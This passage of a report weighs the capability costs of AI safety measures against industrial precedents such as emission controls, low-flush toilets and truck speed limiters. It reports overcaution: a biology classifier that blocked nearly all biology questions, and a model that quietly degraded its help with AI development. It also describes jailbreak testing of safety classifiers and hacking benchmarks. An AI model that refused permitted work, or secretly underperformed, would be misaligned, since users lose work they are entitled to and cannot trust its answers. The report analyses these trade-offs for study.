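probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained Predictors with about the same error. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that both numbers are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it would have to misjudge about 100 critical moments with each of them. If each misjudgement independently had a 1% chance, the probability would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the number only as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence.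 But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A single blind spot, say for one style of manipulation, could produce the same misjudgement with every user, which would make the probability of all 10,000 errors closer to that of a single error.

The argument rests on four main assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of error.
- Training does not greatly increase their share.
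- Training contains no signal that depends on the consequences of answers.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions so as to steer the results.

Bengio and colleagues support the first two assumptions with informal arguments. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly, and they note that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but not confirm it. They also call the third assumption difficult to certify from a model's behaviour. An outside inspector would need to see the training process, which is harder than putting a monitor in a chimney. Besides these four assumptions, the argument needs the ideal Predictor to be safe behind its guardrail, since many individually harmless answers might together cause harm.

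The accuracy half of the argument holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computing. The paper specifies what the data-preparation stage must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it reports no exam scores for a trained Scientist AI. So the "no trade-off" claim means that training for accuracy also improves safety, but the system's tax on Leike's measure remains unknown. The guardrail compares the estimated harm from answering with the estimated harm from silence, so a simple version makes three predictions for every answer, counting the answer itself. If each takes the same amount of computing, the guardrail alone would add a 200% tax.

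The argument does not cover dangers such as deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, and agentic systems built on top of a Predictor. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

### What a system without autonomy forgoes

That last exclusion covers much of what customers now want from AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a human professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it is at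 least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the July 2026 update by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. The evaluators had assessed only 218 of the projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

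A system that only returns probabilities delivers no files, so it would score zero on the index. A freelancer might work faster with its advice, but the index does not measure that gain. On this measure, the penalty for leaving out autonomy rose from 2.5 to 41.3 points in 13 months, although the non-agentic design had not changed. A capability penalty is measured against the best available alternative, so it grows when the alternative improves, whereas the scrubber's 1.7% depends only on the plant and its coal.

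Better models explain only part of the rise. 新智元 reports that the July agents worked with a second agent that checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. According to the same report, the programming work that takes people longest also tends to be hardest for AI, but this pattern did not hold across the index. The steadily growing penalty in the worked example of the agent whose errors compound over a long task may therefore describe coding better than design or video work.

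LawZero's proposed compromise is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail on ordinary agents. The customer would keep most of the agent's abilities but would pay for the checks and lose any harmless actions that the guardrail blocks. Even rare false alarms would matter on long projects. If the guardrail wrongly blocked one action in 1,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Some blocks would do little harm, because the agent could try another way.

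### Costs paid once and costs paid with every use

The safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiment took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Sun and colleagues needed 1,024 chips for 500 training steps on the largest model. In both cases the developer pays for the training once per model and can spread the expense over all its users, as with the development taxes Leike described. Research into better methods and the conversion of LawZero's training data would also be largely one-off costs.

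Safety training affects every later use of a model. Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training halved the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model for as long as anyone used it. Wrongful refusals and guardrail checks also recur with use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another recurring burden, which it calls a monitorability tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can come close to a larger one's ability, and its reasoning is easier for a monitor to follow, but it uses more computing on each answer.

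Research spending can sometimes remove a recurring loss of capability. The reworded examples, for instance, removed most of the DirectRefusal loss. But to deliver the projects that a pure predictor cannot, a developer has to add autonomy, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not extend to the resulting agent.

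## Withholding dangerous abilities: Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Safety training changes how a model behaves on every request. A developer can instead restrict only a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Anthropic did this in 2026 by putting safety classifiers around a finished model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did it by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of a model whose weights it planned to publish.

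### How Fable 5 handles a flagged request

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. They share the same underlying model and differ only in Fable 5's classifiers, which look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs that someone is distilling the model.

When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, and tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

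A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference in ability between the two models on that subject. For hacking, the difference is large. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, Derek Johnson reports that Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16 at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, while Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, came close to 10. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which cut the share of known software flaws it could reproduce in one test set from nearly 80% to 1%. A security engineer who needs that kind of help may therefore get very little from the fallback.

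The classifiers held up fairly well against attempts to bypass them. A bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that works on all kinds of requests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such tricks completely. It wants to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time, and it keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days to help catch them.

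### Who bears the false alarms

At launch, the biology classifier flagged almost every biology question, including harmless ones. Anthropic chose this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the choice lowered the company's time-to-deployment tax but imposed a performance tax on biologists.

Blocking only dangerous requests is hard because good and bad purposes can require the same work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier that August. Staff rewrote the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, got comments from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on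 new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about topics such as symptoms and lab results.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A separate verification programme gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards.

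The 5% figure therefore averages over users who are affected very differently. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 sessions come from people who never ask about these subjects and 50 come from virologists. The fallback rate could then be 5% even if every virologist were denied the newer model. The cost of a scrubber is spread much more evenly, since every household pays in proportion to the electricity it uses.

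In other respects, this safety penalty is about as separable as the cost of a scrubber. Anthropic can improve the classifier, or remove it for an approved customer, without retraining the main model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Inspection is less straightforward. Users are notified of a fallback, but at launch Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's help with building advanced AI without telling users when it did so. The company had disclosed the practice in the technical document that accompanied the model, but a customer could not detect it from a single answer, and a regulator would have needed an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes developers' angry reaction. Anthropic quickly switched to refusals or fallbacks that users could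 see.

The newsletter also objected to the restriction itself, because it held back customers who might build products that compete with Anthropic's. Scrubbers don't raise this problem, since they give their owners no advantage over rivals.

### Why Moonshot built the limit into the model

Anthropic can run classifiers because it controls access to the model. It suspended both models for a time after the launch and later restored them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users all depend on controlling access, and that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. People can also remove the safeguards inside an open-weight model. Adding an ability the model never learned is harder, so a developer that wants a lasting limit on an open-weight model has to set it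 during training.

Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights became public in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Its hacking skill rose as post-training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

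Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
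|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Leike's measure also gives an estimate of the burden on an attacker. If the three attempts at a task were independent, the success rate of a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, so an attacker would need about 28% more attempts per success. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so this estimate is rough, but the burden looks small.

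*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. The company also argued that open models help more organisations check and secure their own software. The scores fit Moonshot's stated aim, because the cut left K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open model, which the fuller version would have overtaken. But a limit set relative to rivals' models rises whenever a rival releases a stronger one.

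Ordinary customers may have lost little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A score for the version with the security material is missing.

Outsiders can download K3.1 Pro and measure how well it hacks, but they can't test Fable 5's underlying model as freely. The size of the cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is harder to check, because Moonshot kept the 90.5% version and the training data.

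### How much filtering can remove

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more of a model's dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, aiming to leave out biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. A first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5%.

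On questions that did not show a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tested how much further training would restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The classifier, which does the most compute-intensive part of the filtering, used about 0.83% as much computing as training did.

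These models were small and performed well below the best models of their size, and the test questions covered fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a dangerous fact that someone else supplies, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

Anthropic's own experiment that month had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Ordinary abilities did not drop significantly at that setting, but filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance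 in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Model size alone is unlikely to explain why Moonshot's removal only trimmed the model's hacking ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a method that removes individual tokens from the training data, since a useful document may contain only a few dangerous passages. The method worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was about as weak on the removed subject as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation.

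The kind of ability probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, and fails on broad tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking seems to fall between the two. A model that can read a large program and find out why it crashes already has much of what it needs to attack that program. Young's theory predicts that this overlap in subject matter between debugging and hacking will persist at any model size, and removing more documents about cyberattacks would leave it in place.

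Unlike classifiers, filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a fuller version for trusted users has to train a second model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way around this, developed with the research firm AE Studio, that adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, only the virology group changes, and the developer can later delete that group. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

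In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, with no loss of general performance. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. If it works at full scale, a limit inside the model would be almost as easy to separate from it as a classifier, and a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive groups.

### How dangerous abilities spread

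A classifier protects one company's service, but other companies may offer the same ability without one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how close open models had come to the strongest American ones. In July, the government testers compared K3 with those American models and with GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models.

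The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Models earn partial credit for progress toward a working attack. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Complete exploits, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
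| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the first column shows what those models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

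Closed models also keep their lead only briefly. Shortly before, UK AISI had found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If that lag persists, a classifier on a closed model gives defenders a few months before people can get a similar ability without the classifier. It hinders virologists and security engineers for as long as Anthropic keeps it on.

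Distillation could shorten the lag. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build K3. Forkast reported that Anthropic had earlier made public accusations involving about 24,000 accounts. Some American supporters of open weights consider distillation legitimate.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Fable 5's classifiers may also have limited the copy's hacking skills. The classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Fable 5's answers would contain few examples of hacking. A model that learned from it could match Fable 5 on ordinary tests and still lag at exploits, as K3 did. If this is right, a safety classifier reduces the danger from a rival's model without the rival's cooperation.

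There are reasons to doubt it. Moonshot unveiled K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5's launch, which left little time to use the answers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 also lagged in mathematics, which Anthropic's classifiers did not cover. Any protection was also brief, since three months later Moonshot had a model that solved 90.5% of its exploit tasks. Moonshot attributed the improvement to its own training material.

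Demand for these models is strong. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can supply that capacity. American companies have adopted Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, The Record reported. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

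If Fable 5 keeps sending a security engineer's requests to a weaker model, the engineer can run an open model instead, which limits the capability penalty Anthropic can impose on its customers.

Hacking also has military value, but neither company's safeguard denies the ability to its own government. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, and Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro with the security material included. The week before Moonshot's release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with restrictions on AI tools for finding software flaws. Such export controls can stop a company from providing a service or program abroad, but they cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

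### How safeguards spread

Copying can also spread safety techniques. A second scrubber costs about as much as the first, but a second developer can reuse a data filter and pay only to run it. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, and their complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reused an existing filter for hazardous biological and other weapons knowledge when it trained its open-weight model.

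Secrecy limits this kind of copying. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about how they prepare their training data because they worry about competition and copyright. Some of the secrecy is also a precaution. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, because the collection could help someone make a biological weapon.

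O'Brien later warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. Aggressive filtering might work for a time, O'Brien wrote, but would stop working as models became more capable. Developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have also adopted filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) described filtering's resistance to tampering in such models as still untested.

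## Rules that cut performance: car engines, toilets and truck speed limiters

Government rules have sometimes made products work worse. Pollution rules made American cars of the early 1970s burn more fuel and run less smoothly, the first low-flush toilets often needed a second flush, and speed limiters keep heavy trucks in the European Union to about 90 km/h. These are the closest industrial precedents for a capability penalty, because customers felt the loss whenever they used the product. Engineers eventually recovered most of the performance lost to the car and toilet rules, but they cannot do the same for trucks because the rule limits speed itself.

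### How pollution rules weakened car engines

The 1970 Clean Air Act required cars sold in the United States in the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). Nobody knew in 1970 how to achieve this. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's chief sponsor, as accepting that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

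Milder national limits on exhaust emissions had applied since the 1968 model year. Until 1975, carmakers met them mostly by changing how the engine burned its fuel, which tended to waste fuel or power.

One change was lower compression. A gasoline engine squeezes its mixture of air and fuel before lighting it, and the compression ratio, *r*, measures how tightly. An ideal engine turns a share 1 − 1/*r*^0.4 of the fuel's heat into work, which is 59.0% at a ratio of 9.3 and 56.5% at 8.0. Real engines are much less efficient, but the relative loss of about 4% is a fair guide. *The Effects of Engine Variables and Exhaust Gas Recirculation on Emissions* (1978) describes tests of one large V8 at these two ratios. At high speed and load, the engine could use less fuel at 9.3, even within limits on hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Carmakers lowered compression because a tightly compressed mixture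 tends to explode too early unless the fuel has a high octane rating. Refiners got much of their octane from lead, which ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers expected to need.

Carmakers also delayed the spark. A spark plug normally fires just before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, so that the pressure peaks as the piston starts down. With a later spark, the fuel burns at a lower peak temperature, which forms less nitrogen oxide, and the hotter exhaust burns off more hydrocarbons. But the piston is further down by the time the pressure peaks, so the same amount of fuel pushes it less.

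Exhaust recirculation sends some burned gas back into the cylinder. The gas cannot burn again, so it absorbs heat and cools the flame. It also takes up room that fresh air and fuel would have filled. The National Research Council says this method keeps most of a vehicle's performance, but that depends on how much exhaust is recirculated. According to a National Academies report that considered a proposed nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams a mile, recirculating 20% or more of the exhaust would waste a lot of fuel and make cars dangerously hard to drive.

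### How much the cars lost

LaPointe (1973), in *Factors Affecting Vehicle Fuel Economy*, estimated that the typical 1973 car got 22% fewer miles per gallon than its 1967 equivalent on Ford's city-suburban test route. Emission controls accounted for 60% of the decline, or about 13 percentage points, and heavier cars with bigger engines for the rest. Cantwell, Kinnear and Russell (1975), in *The Effect of Emission Standards and Gasoline Quality on Fuel Consumption*, put the average loss in fuel economy between 1967 and 1974 at 14%. A car that gets 14% fewer miles per gallon needs 16% more fuel for the same trip, which is Leike's measure applied to fuel. That 16% is nearly ten times the 1.7% of its output that a power plant loses to a scrubber. In return, the 1973 and 1974 models emitted about 65% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than cars without emission controls, according to the White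 House (1975).

Early emissions controls also damaged drivability, which is how smoothly a car starts, idles and responds to the pedal. In *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards*, Bresnahan and Yao (1985) used econometric methods to put a money value on the lost performance. For the first standards of the 1970s, it exceeded both the cost of the pollution equipment and the cost of the extra fuel. Counting only spending on equipment and fuel would have missed the largest cost, and an estimate of AI compliance costs could easily miss the value of legitimate work that a system refuses to do.

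Some car owners responded by tampering with the emission controls. The National Research Council links this tampering to the cars' poorer driveability and fuel economy. Electricity customers had no such reason to disconnect a power plant's scrubber.

American carmakers changed how they rated engines around 1972, so horsepower figures from before and after are not directly comparable. Before then they usually advertised gross horsepower, measured on a bare engine without its normal exhaust system, air cleaner or accessories. They then switched to net horsepower, measured with that equipment fitted, which could lower the same engine's rating by a fifth or more. Autocar's *When American cars swapped muscle for MPG* reports that the Ford Mustang went from a 250-horsepower V8 to a 100-horsepower four-cylinder engine. These were different engines in different cars, and if the 250 is a gross figure,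 part of the drop comes from the change in measurement.

The EPA's annual data begin in 1975, after the switch. The table uses figures from EPA (2026), and its fourth column shows power divided by weight.

| Model year | Average horsepower | Weight (lb) | Horsepower per 1,000 lb | 0–60 mph (seconds) | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | 34 | – | 13.1 |
| 1980 | 104 | 3,228 | 32 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
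| 1985 | 114 | 3,271 | 35 | 14.1 | 21.3 |
| 1990 | 135 | 3,426 | 39 | 11.5 | 21.2 |
| 2000 | 181 | 3,821 | 47 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 2024 | 258 | 4,354 | 59 | 7.5 | 27.2 |

Average horsepower in EPA's series fell from 137 in 1975 to a low of 102 in 1981, and the preliminary figure for 2025 is 264. I doubt that emission rules explain most of the fall, though people often blame them. Cars also became 21% lighter between 1975 and 1981, so power per pound fell by only about 6%. EPA attributes the weight loss to higher fuel prices and to fuel economy standards, which are separate from the emission limits. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, found that horsepower dropped mostly in larger cars and stayed fairly stable in small ones. The emission rules reduced performance most before 1975, in years the EPA series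 doesn't cover.

### How catalysts and computers won the performance back

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe. The first ones passed the exhaust over small amounts of platinum and related metals, which helped carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. No new American car had one in 1974, and about four in five had one a year later. Because the converter cleaned the gas after it left the engine, engineers could move the spark timing and fuel mixture back towards their best settings. In effect, the converter turned much of the capability penalty into a compliance cost, because the safety measure was now a separate box outside the engine, much like a scrubber.

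Austin and Hellman (1974), in *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models*, calculated from EPA tests that the 1975 models would go 13.8% further on a gallon than the 1974 models if buyers chose the same mix of cars. They attributed 11.5% to better emission controls and engine tuning. General Motors cars improved by 28%. Cantwell and colleagues estimated that the 1975 models had recovered about half of the earlier loss. If 1974 cars got 86% of the 1967 mileage, the 1975 cars got about 98% by the first estimate and about 93% by the second. Either way, the converter had removed at least about half of the fuel penalty in one model year.

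Carmakers could have met the 1975 limits in several other ways. Chen and colleagues report that carmakers chose catalytic converters partly because the alternatives wasted fuel and buyers wanted economical cars after the 1973 oil embargo. The industry had been pessimistic beforehand, and a 1973 Chrysler advertisement warned that owning and driving a car after 1975 could cost as much as $1,300 extra, or roughly $5,000 in 2002 dollars. Chen and colleagues collected estimates of the converter's effect on a 1975 car, which ranged from a net saving of $65 to a net saving of $310 in 2002 dollars.

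Nitrogen oxides took longer to control. A converter that handles all three pollutants has to add oxygen to two of them and remove it from the third, which works only if the engine mixes almost exactly 14.7 pounds of air with each pound of fuel. A carburettor cannot hold the mixture that steady, so carmakers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that continuously corrected the fuel supply. These three-way systems, together with fuel injection, were in under 5% of new cars in 1980 and 69% in 1981.

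The electronics then helped engines produce more power. *Energy Conservation with Increased Compression Ratio and Electronic Knock Control* (1979) describes a system that detects premature explosions and corrects for them, so a high-compression engine can run on ordinary 91-octane fuel. The Department of Energy's *Average Horsepower Reaches All-Time High for Model Year 2021 Light-Duty Vehicles* (2022) reports that average horsepower rose by about 84% between 1975 and 2021 while engines shrank by 40%.

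Cars regained most of the lost fuel economy about seven years after the first national emission limits in 1968, and the computer-controlled converter became standard after 13 years. Average power per pound was back above its 1975 level by 1985, and average horsepower passed its 1975 level in the early 1990s.

Regulators helped the recovery by postponing deadlines. According to Chen and colleagues, the limits planned for 1975 were delayed until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit planned for 1976 from 0.4 to 1.0 grams a mile, and the national standard did not reach 0.4 until 1994. Cantwell and colleagues had forecast that the original limits would prevent the 40% improvement in fuel economy that the government wanted. Average fuel economy rose 47% between 1975 and 1980, but cars had become much lighter and the strictest limits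 were not yet in force, so the rise was not a proper test of the forecast.

A car can also be better than earlier models and still be worse than it could have been. *Investigation of the fuel economy potential of three late-model automobiles* reports tests of three V8 cars from the 1970s, and found that their fuel economy would improve by 11 to 40% if engineers could set the engines without regard to emissions. Some of these cars already had catalytic converters. Buyers couldn't see that part of the loss, because no showroom sold the same car without the rule.

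### Toilets that needed two flushes

A 1992 U.S. law limited new toilets to 1.6 gallons per flush, effective in 1994 for household models. Toilets from the 1980s typically used 3.5 gallons. Many of the first replacements were old designs with less water in the tank, and owners complained of clogs and of having to flush twice, which used up much of the water savings. Some people brought larger toilets over from Canada or bought old ones from salvage yards, and members of Congress tried to repeal the limit.

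The early models varied widely, but buyers couldn't easily tell good ones from bad ones. In 2003 water utilities in the United States and Canada began backing an independent test, Maximum Performance. Testers load a toilet with soybean paste, flush it and publish the number of grams it can clear. Manufacturers competed on the results by widening the flush valve and the passage out of the bowl, so that the smaller amount of water left the bowl faster. By 2007 the EPA had a voluntary label for toilets that used only 1.28 gallons per flush and cleared at least 350 grams.

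The limit had been in force for nearly a decade before the testing began, so public measurement probably contributed to the later improvement. It gave manufacturers a reason to reduce the performance penalty as well as water use. The exam scores and refusal rates that researchers publish for AI models could give developers a similar reason to reduce the capability penalties of safer designs.

### A limit that engineers cannot win back

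A speed limiter cuts a truck's fuel supply when the truck reaches a set speed. A 1992 European directive required limiters on goods vehicles over 12 tonnes and capped their speed at 90 km/h (56 mph). A 2002 amendment extended the rule to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes.

Any speed cap makes trips longer, and a better engine doesn't help. American law lets a truck driver spend 11 hours a day at the wheel. Without a cap, a truck that held 75 mph on a rural highway for all 11 hours would cover 825 miles. The table shows the effect of the three caps that American regulators considered. The energy of a moving truck rises with the square of its speed, so each cap also reduces the force of a crash.

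| Cap | Miles in 11 hours | Extra driving time per mile | Less energy in a crash at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 mph | 748 | 10% | 18% |
| 65 mph | 715 | 15% | 25% |
| 60 mph | 660 | 25% | 36% |

The time column uses Leike's measure again. It overstates the loss because few trucks hold 75 mph all day, but no redesign of the truck would lower the figure.

Physics makes it very likely that crashes at the capped speed are less severe. The effect on the number of crashes is much harder to establish, even after three decades of European experience. Europe's trucks, cars and roads were all improving while limiters were introduced, and the rule covered a whole class of vehicles at once, leaving few comparable trucks without limiters. Safety advocates sent American regulators foreign studies that reported changes in crash rates over the same years. The regulators replied that they could not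 tell whether the limiters had caused the changes, or whether American drivers and trucks would behave the same way.

### Why the American limiter rule failed

In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, the main industry group, joined the safety group Road Safe America and others in asking for a 68 mph cap on trucks over 26,000 pounds, according to FleetOwner. Schneider National and nine other carriers also filed a petition. Many fleets already limited their trucks' speed to save fuel, so a rule would have cost them little and slowed their faster competitors.

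FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) describes a truck speed limiter rule that the two federal agencies responsible for truck safety proposed in 2016. They estimated that the rule would cost $209 million to $1.56 billion a year, depending on the maximum speed. They also estimated that a 65 mph cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, along with $848 million in fuel and emissions.

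The main opponents were drivers who own their trucks. Their association argued that limiters would tire drivers and that the agencies had largely ignored the cost of congestion. Truckers usually earn by the mile, so slower trucks also reduce their income. Other critics feared that cars would rear-end slower trucks or take risks to pass them. They also complained about trucks overtaking one another. A truck going 65 mph needs more than two minutes and about two and a half miles to gain the 200 feet required to pass one going 64 mph.

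United Parcel Service, one of the largest carriers, shared the worry about differences in speed, so the industry did not divide neatly by size. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, one of the two agencies, revived the idea on its own in 2022 and received 15,638 comments. About 300 offered some support, and more than 15,000 opposed it.

Both agencies withdrew the 2016 proposal on 24 July 2025, which also ended the 2022 plan. Their notice gives many reasons. The strongest is that the agencies had never estimated how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause, only how much less severe crashes would be. They also expected automatic emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes, and they objected that a cap of 68 mph or less would override the many states that allow trucks to go faster. Politics also played a part. Trucking Dive reports that the transportation secretary,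 Sean Duffy, had announced the withdrawal in June as part of a "pro-trucker package" and called the rule absurd.

Automatic braking suggests one way engineering can help with a permanent penalty. It may justify a higher speed cap, though it cannot make a truck faster under the existing one. The American Trucking Associations made this argument and asked for a 70 mph cap for trucks with such systems.

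### What made the losses bearable

Few buyers would have accepted a worse car voluntarily. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who wrote in 1970 that individual consumers would not pay more for cleaner cars and that regulation therefore had to shape the market. It quotes no carmaker on this point. The Clean Air Act covered every new car sold in the United States, including imports, and a carmaker risked a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits. The EPA granted temporary waivers, and about a third of gasoline cars in 1981 and 1982 had a looser limit on carbon monoxide, but no company could sell an uncontrolled car. A driver who disliked the 1973 models could keep an older car or tamper with a new one, but neither choice gave a rival manufacturer any business.

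The truck proposal would also have covered the whole industry, but it would have taken away speed that drivers were already using. Owner-drivers were the unrestricted rivals, and they organised to stay unrestricted. European truckers have lived with a permanent speed cap for decades, so permanence alone does not make a rule impossible. But under a permanent cap, the people who lose have no improvement to wait for and a lasting reason to fight the rule.

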